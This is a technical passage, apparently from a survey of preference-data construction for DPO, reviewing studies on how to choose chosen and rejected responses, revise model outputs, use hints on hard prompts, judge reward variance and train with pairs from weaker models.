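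To find a better rule, the researchers drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's scores. They selected seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each. Two of the models had been through only SFT, and the other two were finished instruction-tuned models. The table shows length-controlled win rates when the chosen response was the highest-scoring of the 200.

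| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B, SFT only | Mistral-7B, SFT only | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8 | 15.9 | 43.1 | 33.5 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 19.6 | 48.1 | 34.2 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 18.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 17.3 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 17.6 | 16.1 | 38.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 8.0 | 25.9 | 19.8 |
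| (No preference training) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 17.6 |

A rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave the best result for all four models. Its advantage over the lowest-scoring response ranged from 0.7 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 5.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about equally well with rejected responses anywhere from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu$. Using rejected responses almost as good as the chosen ones gave much worse results, and the training loss on those pairs barely fell.

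Improving the chosen response also helped. With the rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$, moving the chosen one from $\mu$ to $\mu + 2\sigma$ raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.8% to 48.2%. Moving it further, to the best of the 200 responses, made no difference.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of using the lowest-scoring responses as the rejected ones to overfitting. The expected gap between the best and worst scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and they argue that the model learns little from the DPO loss when the gap is so large. However, DPO uses only which response was chosen, not the reward model's scores, and every pair starts with a margin of zero whatever the gap. A likelier explanation is that the worst of 200 responses often fails in an unusual way, such as by wandering off topic. The model can quickly learn to tell such a response from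 the chosen one without learning to choose between its ordinary responses. This would also explain why these pairs had the lowest training loss.

Xiao and colleagues recommend a simpler rule than estimating a distribution. It takes the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, though for a normal distribution it averages about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$. With this rule, results improved for all four models as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. The pattern was similar with a different reward model.

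Using hundreds of samples brings a modest gain for the computation required. With 400 samples and the rejected response at $\mu - 2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1%. This is four points above the researchers' own result with five samples, but only one point above the 48.2% another group had published for the same model, also with five samples. Going from two samples to five helped much more, adding 13 points.

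*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) accepts a chosen response only if it meets a basic standard of correctness, since the best of several responses may still be bad, and accepts a rejected response only if it has a definite flaw. It also uses each response in at most two pairs, so that the model doesn't overfit to a few texts. *DCRM* (2025) ranks possible pairs by their difference in reward, adjusted for how far apart the two responses are, which favors pairs that differ mainly in quality.

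If labels are expensive, a developer might want to choose which pairs to label before knowing any scores. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared random pairs with an active selection method that picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, active selection did not reliably improve win rate, and it made each cycle of labeling and training take about 20 times as long. It did prevent some failures. With one judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. The experiment tested only one active selection method, so others may do better.

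### Why the chosen response matters more

Pan and colleagues use their formula for the optimum of DPO to explain why good chosen responses matter. At that optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot (\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the response's shares among the chosen and rejected responses.

| Response | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $\pi_w$ | $\pi_l$ | $\pi_w/\pi_l$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot \pi_w/\pi_l$ | Final probability |
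|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 1.16, and dividing each by this total gives the final probabilities. A rises because it is three times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. B is equally common in both, but still falls slightly because the probabilities have to add up to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratios are squared and A reaches 0.78. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common value, A would exceed 0.999, though real training usually stops well short of the optimum.

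The choice of rejected responses can matter little. Suppose C is split into two equally bad responses, C1 and C2, each with half of C's share in every column. If C1 then appears four times as often as C2 among the rejected responses, with their combined share unchanged, A's final probability falls only from 0.52 to 0.50. C1 and C2 both end up unlikely either way because neither is common among the chosen responses.

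The chosen responses also limit how good the model can become. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the optimum is $\pi_w$, so the model learns to write like the chosen responses but no better.

However, the formula alone doesn't prove that chosen responses matter more in general. A response's ratio doubles if its share among the chosen responses doubles or if its share among the rejected ones halves. Good responses that end up among the rejected can therefore do real harm.

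Pan and colleagues tested the effects of chosen and rejected responses separately by training Tulu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they used a large reward model to sort five responses into quality levels from worst to best. They then fixed one response in the pair and varied the other. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model's win rate before this training was 12.7%.

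| Chosen response | Rejected response | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the chosen response from a low-quality one to the best one added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved the result by at most 2.9 points. Using the worst of five responses as the rejected one gave the best results on both sets of prompts. This is compatible with the results of Xiao and colleagues, because the worst of five responses is rarely as extreme as the worst of 200.

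Changing one side of a pair also changes the quality gap between the two responses, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. When they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap about the same, the win rate rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the same chosen responses and widened the gap by using worse rejected ones, it rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Rejected responses contribute almost nothing when the chosen responses are fixed, the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current model, and $\beta$ is small. Pan and colleagues show that DPO is then close to SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. Because probabilities always add up to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples. The updates against the rejected responses therefore cancel out, as long as the pairs have similar weights. In experiments, this form of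 DPO scored 37.6 on UltraFeedback and 19.0 on Open Assistant 2, compared with 35.8 and 18.7 for SFT. The argument doesn't apply when the rejected response is the worst of several samples, because the updates against the worst samples don't average to zero.

### Responses that appear in no pair

Pan and colleagues also argue that a dataset must cover the kinds of high-quality responses the model should learn to write. They base this on their theorem that a DPO step doesn't affect responses outside the dataset. But the theorem assumes that training can adjust each response separately. Real models share parameters across responses, which is why training on one set of prompts can improve a model's answers to new prompts.

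Even a model with a separate score for every response wouldn't behave exactly as the theorem describes. Suppose it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.5, and a response outside the dataset 0.3. A step that raises the chosen response's score by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.1 also raises the third response's probability from 0.300 to 0.308, because the probabilities have to add up to one.

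The practical conclusion is weaker than the theorem. A dataset doesn't need to contain the exact responses a developer wants, but DPO can't directly encourage a quality that the chosen responses never show. For example, if the model never checks its arithmetic, training it on preferences between its own samples is unlikely to teach it to.

### Editing the model's own response

One way to build a preference pair is to correct a response the model has already written. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called CLAIR. The model being trained writes a response, and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were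 in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number to three and kept most of the rest.

Making a preference pair by lightly editing one of the model's own responses gives a clearer training signal about what was wrong. The two responses are identical up to the first change, so their contributions to the DPO gradient cancel exactly there. At the first change, training directly raises the probability of the corrected token and lowers that of the original. Later words that are the same in both responses follow slightly different text, so their contributions cancel only partly. Two unrelated responses may differ in tone, length and structure as well as accuracy, and the loss doesn't separate the difference that mattered from the others.

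To test the method, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built several datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo judged two of Llama's own responses. In another, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a completely new chosen response, and Llama's own response was the rejected one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset for 18 passes and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They also compared DPO with a loss they call APO-zero:

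$$-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad r = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

$r_w$ and $r_l$ are the values of $r$ for the chosen and rejected responses. DPO only has to increase the difference between them, while APO-zero explicitly raises $r_w$ and lowers $r_l$. The table shows the average change in points over the 18 tests, for two versions of the benchmark.

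| Pairs | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own response and its revision | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Two of the model's own responses | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Own response and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |

The same strong model produced the chosen responses in the first and third rows, so the large difference between these rows probably comes from the small edits. With APO-zero, revisions also did better than pairs of the model's own responses, but with ordinary DPO they did worse on one version of the benchmark and about equally well on the other. The best result on AlpacaEval 2 came from training on pairs of the model's own responses with another variant of the loss.

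The third row also shows that DPO with fixed chosen responses does not always resemble SFT. SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's new responses improved the average score by 0.5 and 2.7 points, while DPO lowered it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used rejected responses from the starting model throughout 18 passes instead of sampling new ones, so nothing ensured that the downward pushes would keep cancelling out.

The model may still be unlikely to produce a revised response. Before training, the revised responses were much less likely for Llama than its own, and after training they were still less likely than the rejected ones. Although the edits were described as "minimal", a response and its revision shared only 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two of Llama's own responses. A developer should therefore compare each revision's log-probability with those of the model's own responses,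 and could ask for a smaller edit if the revision's is far outside the normal range.

Very small edits carry the opposite risk, likelihood displacement, which a developer can check for with the CHES score. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Polish language model with DPO-Positive, a version of DPO designed to prevent this displacement.

For some instructions, a developer can create the contrast by changing the prompt. Lambert gives the example of asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter "g". The same model writes one poem with the rule about the letter "g" in the prompt and another without it. The first becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, and the developer stores both with the full prompt. *CARL* (2026) applies this idea to planning tasks, and keeps a pair only if the response to the full prompt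 is valid. The developer needs no stronger model, but the model must be able to follow the instruction at least some of the time.

### Prompts on which every response fails

Sampling more responses is an inefficient way to get a correct answer to a hard prompt. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, 64 samples have only a 47% chance of including a success. The same problem affects reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which compares the reward of each response with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. As *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, if every response in the group fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

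*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several proposed solutions on a graph search task. Rewards for partial progress, incentives for diverse responses and better ways of crediting individual steps all failed if the starting model never found a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set enabled the model to eventually solve the original hard task.

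When easier versions aren't available, the developer can give the model a hint while it is generating responses. Suppose a hint raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 20%. The chance of getting at least one correct response from eight samples then rises from less than 1% to 83%. Researchers have tried several kinds of hint:

- *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reveals the first part of a reference solution if all the model's attempts have failed. It keeps a guided response only if it scores higher than every unguided response to the same prompt, because the start of a solution may not help.
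- *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints. This model gets the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, so it can address the particular mistake.
- *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) uses only the model's failed attempts. If every attempt ran out of space, for example, the hint is to think more concisely.
- Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, work on the model's internal representation of the text. They adjust the start of a failed attempt so that the known answer becomes more likely, then let the model continue from there. Some of these continuations reached correct answers that the original attempts had missed.

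These methods mostly use reinforcement learning, but a developer could adapt them for DPO by using a successful response written with a hint as the chosen response and an ordinary failed response as the rejected one. The prompt in the dataset should leave out the hint, and the response shouldn't refer to it, because the model won't have the hint when it is deployed. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* instructs the model not to mention the hint.

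The chosen response may be very unlikely for the model without the hint, so the developer should calculate its log-probability under the original prompt. The shortest hint that works is probably the best, because the model then produces more of the response itself. A hint that nearly gives away the answer is also more likely to produce a correct answer with poor reasoning. If no hint produces a reasonable response, the prompt may be too hard for now, and it is better to return to it after the model has improved on easier prompts.

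### A judge suited to the model

The pairs also depend on how well the judge can tell the model's responses apart. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that in reinforcement learning, an accurate reward model can still lead to slow progress if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the model being trained is likely to write.

Their measure is the reward variance, the variance of the scores of responses sampled from the model. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent samples. Suppose a model writes one of two responses, each with probability one half. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the responses correctly, but the variance is 0.0001 with the first reward model and 0.16 with the second.

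Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a given amount is at least on the order of the variance to the power of −1/3. In the example, the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the first reward model. Lower variance makes the gradient smaller, and they prove that the gradient can't recover quickly during training.

Because the variance depends on which responses the model writes, different models may need different reward models. For example, a reward model might give a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to everything else. It would be useful for a model that sometimes writes the excellent response, but almost useless for one that never does.

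To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five reward models to predict its preferences, using different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs of Pythia's own responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models, with all scores adjusted to the same scale.

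| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with scores moved closer together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

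The artificial reward model, which was perfectly accurate but had low variance, led to much slower improvement than less accurate ones. In the first passes through the data, training on some of the less accurate models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across all six reward models (five trained and one artificial), improvement in the true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, although this is partly due to the artificial model.

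High variance isn't enough if the scores are inaccurate. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own scores but not in the true reward. The best reward model depended on the language model being trained. In the main experiment, long training with an inaccurate reward model could also lower the true reward.

The theorem applies to reinforcement learning that uses the scores directly. It doesn't carry over to DPO without changes, because DPO uses the scores only to pick and label pairs. The two versions of ArmoRM would rank responses in the same order, so they would produce identical best-and-worst pairs. Razin and colleagues also note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several responses.

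Real judges make errors, however, and the errors matter more when the scores are close together. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true difference between two responses is also 1, the judge ranks them correctly 76% of the time. If the true difference is 0.1, that falls to 53%. A judge that gives whole-number scores may also give many of a model's responses the same score, and tied responses can't form a preference pair.

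Before building a full dataset, a developer can score several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and look at how much the scores vary within each prompt. It also helps to have people or a stronger judge label some pairs of these responses. A public benchmark isn't a good substitute for these labels. In the table, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 76% accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but 59% accurate on Pythia's.

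A high win rate doesn't show that the training pairs were well chosen if the same judge chose the pairs and scored the comparisons. When Oh and colleagues used a small, weak reward model as the judge, the trained models often won more than 90% of the comparisons it scored, while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. With a stronger reward model, the win rates were only 50–60%, but benchmark accuracy generally fell less.

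The right judge can also change during training. As a model improves, its responses may all become good enough that the original judge can no longer separate them. Meta's annotators similarly found more near-ties in later batches for Llama 2. A developer can catch this by rechecking the spread of scores each time they sample new responses, and can replace the judge if most of the differences are too small to trust.

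## Using pairs from weaker models

Good chosen responses are expensive if they have to come from a stronger model, and for some tasks no stronger model exists. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that a model can improve by training on pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other in a useful way. They call the difference in quality the delta.

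Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the pairs the hypothesis describes, the chosen response has a higher $\mu$ than the rejected one, but no higher than the model can already achieve, so SFT on it doesn't help and may do harm. Preference training on the pair still raises the model's quality above that of the chosen response. The hypothesis is only that such pairs occur naturally, so some weak pairs may not work.

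### Evidence that a difference can be enough

Geng and colleagues removed every response from UltraFeedback that was written by a model with a Chatbot Arena rating above 1,100. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, rated 1,091, compared with 1,176 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Trained model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
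|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The larger model gained only 0.6 points from DPO but lost 7.8 from imitating the same chosen responses. The weak responses did much less harm as one side of a comparison than as examples to copy.

A weaker model can still write the better response to a particular prompt. To rule this out, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses as the chosen ones and those of a 3B model from the same family as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Starting from the same 63.9, SFT on the model's own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the chosen and rejected responses swapped lowered it to 63.2. The gain is again small, but it depends on which response is labeled as chosen.

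A third experiment used an easily counted feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
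| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two led the model to turn nearly every word into a heading. This is strong evidence that a model can go beyond both responses in a pair. It also shows the danger, because the pairs indicate that more headings are better but not how many are enough. The same could happen with any other consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, including one the developer hasn't noticed.

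### Matching Tülu 3 with small generators

Tülu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3. Geng and colleagues describe how its developers made the preference data for the 8B model. They collected 271,000 prompts and sampled responses from strong models, including some with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response the rejected one. The developers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs with DPO.

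Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the strong generators with two small models from the same family. The larger one wrote every chosen response and the other, one size down, wrote every rejected one, so no judge was needed. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. The table shows averages on 11 benchmarks.

| Pairs used to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after training |
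|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | – | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models matched the Tülu 3 dataset. It also worked for OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which reached 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on its original preference data.

The small models are stronger on some benchmarks than these averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice Tülu-3-8B-SFT's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 after training may just reflect learning from a stronger model. The gain in instruction-following is harder to explain this way, because Qwen scored 64.0 on IFEval, below Tülu's 71.3, and training still raised Tülu's score to 78.6. On two reasoning benchmarks where Qwen was also much weaker, Tülu's score rose by less than one point.

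To find out how large the difference has to be, the researchers made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, and then leveled off.

The quality of the chosen responses mattered mainly until the model generating them was about as good as the model being trained. Beyond that point, a stronger generator added little. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, gave a smaller gain than the gap between them and the rejected responses would predict. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model did better than SFT on responses from the 72B model.

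Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. The log-probabilities of both responses in a pair fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then pushes the model away from good behavior.

The size rule mislabels some pairs, but the errors seem to matter little. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule's on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule.

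But a larger model can be worse in some respects. Qwen 3B was easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with an average resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Training on this pair lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 dataset also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be partly responsible.

### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression. Each example is a random vector $x$ from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. The correct label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is the vector of ideal parameters. The accuracy of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. For example, an angle of 36° gives an accuracy of 80%.

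For each example, a stronger teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen label $y_c$ and a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected label $y_r$. The student minimizes $-(\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x))$, a simplified preference loss with no sigmoid or reference model. One example moves the student by an amount proportional to $(y_c - y_r)x$, so examples on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all examples, the update points in the direction

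$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points toward $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however bad both of them are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Training can improve the student if

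$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v\rangle,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's normalized parameters and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this rarely happens. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

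The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the errors of these two teachers and the student are all perpendicular to each other, moving the student along $v$ raises its accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%, and moving it further makes it worse than it was at the start. If the teachers instead err in the same direction, still perpendicular to the student's errors, most of their errors cancel in the subtraction, and the student can reach about 87%.

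This is an argument for taking both generators from one family, since related models probably share many weaknesses. But any trait they don't share remains in the update, whether or not it is related to quality.

### When style predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that using the same two generators for every prompt turns their habits into a shortcut. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen generator's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected generator's. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the responses, can identify the chosen one with accuracy

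$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have bullet points, only the chosen response has them in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. In another 38%, both responses or neither have them, and guessing is right half the time. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is therefore right for 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs. Collecting more pairs from the same generators doesn't change this figure.

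The formula also applies to useful features. If the larger model answers 80% of math questions correctly and the smaller one 30%, correctness also predicts the label 75% of the time. The training loss does not favor correctness over bullet points.

A dataset-wide average can hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullet points for math and the smaller one uses more for creative writing, the two may use them equally often overall. Bullet points still predict the label within each kind of prompt, and a model can easily tell math from creative writing.

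When many models generate the responses and a judge chooses between them, the model that uses more bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. This makes bullet points less useful for predicting which response was chosen. They still help predict it if better models generally use more bullet points, or if the judge favors them.

Curci and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They described each response by 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols that mark the final answer, and trained a simple classifier on these features to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random chosen response a higher score than a random rejected one, so 50% is chance. The AUROC was 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for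 another.

To test the effect on training, they started with a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which a language-model judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts and had a larger and a smaller model from the same family write new responses. They did this with five pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. The table shows the change in benchmark score, averaged over four benchmarks for OLMo2-1B-SFT and seven for the others.

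| Trained model | Many generators with a judge | Single pairs, average | Nine generators without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

None of the five single pairs raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's score by more than 0.7 points. During training, the models separated chosen from rejected responses much more accurately with single pairs than with the original data, yet their benchmark scores hardly improved, as one would expect if they were learning a shortcut. However, Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results.

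For the last column, the researchers sorted nine generators into three tiers by benchmark scores and always took the chosen response from a higher tier. This helped three of the four models, mostly with instruction-following, but the first three gained far less than from the original dataset. Some of the benefit may come from generators that weren't in the single pairs. When the researchers mixed nearly the same generators as in the single pairs, the four models gained on average only about 0.2 points more than with single pairs, so diversity alone accounts for little of the gap in these experiments. The judge or the particular responses in the original dataset probably matter more.

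### How Olmo 3 combined both kinds of pairs

The Allen Institute for AI used the size rule for its next family of open models (*Olmo 3*, 2025). For the ordinary chat model, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The developers also made pairs with a GPT judge. At first, they only updated the older method with a better judge and better generators, and saw no improvement over the previous dataset. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, leaving little difference within each pair. Results improved when they included responses from weak models for every prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one.

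| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Previous dataset, from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Updated generators and GPT judge | 55.4 |
| … with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| … and the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

The size rule and the GPT-judged pairs worked about equally well alone, though the size rule was much better for math and the GPT-judged pairs were better for instruction-following. Combining them was almost three points better than using either alone. About two thirds of the gain over the size rule alone came from one benchmark, BigBench-Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

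The developers also addressed an obvious shortcut, response length. In a fifth of the size-rule pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The model's answers became shorter, which lowered some math scores after DPO but led to better results after reinforcement learning.

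The preference pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 came from the same two Qwen models, with their reasoning included. SFT on the chosen responses lowered a 7B model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The larger Qwen model, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2, so it wasn't weaker than the model being trained. The developers think SFT lowered the score because the model had already trained on better demonstrations.

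The later *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing these reasoning pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. DPO at first made the model less accurate. The developers fixed this by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the parts. They hadn't had this problem when they used the same recipe on an ordinary model, so a bad result doesn't always mean that the pairs are bad.

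### Why the studies disagree

Curci and colleagues also tested the pair used for Olmo 3, with responses from Qwen3 32B preferred over those from Qwen3 0.6B. It raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average by 0.67 points, compared with 5.7 points for the 7B Olmo 3 model. The pair can therefore work, and the difference in gains must come at least partly from the trained model, the prompts or the training.

One difference is how strong the generators were relative to the trained model. In the most successful small-generator experiment, the chosen responses came from a model about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the rejected ones came from a clearly weaker model. Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller models. Their Gemma pair used the 27B model for chosen responses and the 9B model for rejected ones. These models scored 80.7 and 79.5 on GSM8K, while OLMo2-1B-SFT scored 51.9. Both generators were therefore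 much better at math than the trained model and almost equal to each other, much like the pairings that harmed Tülu-3-8B-SFT. This can't explain every poor result, because pairs with a much wider gap between the generators also did poorly.

In the successful Qwen 2.5 data, the rejected responses were slightly longer on average, perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. In the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs that Curci and colleagues used, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time. But their OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias and still gave poor results, so length explains at most part of the difference in results.

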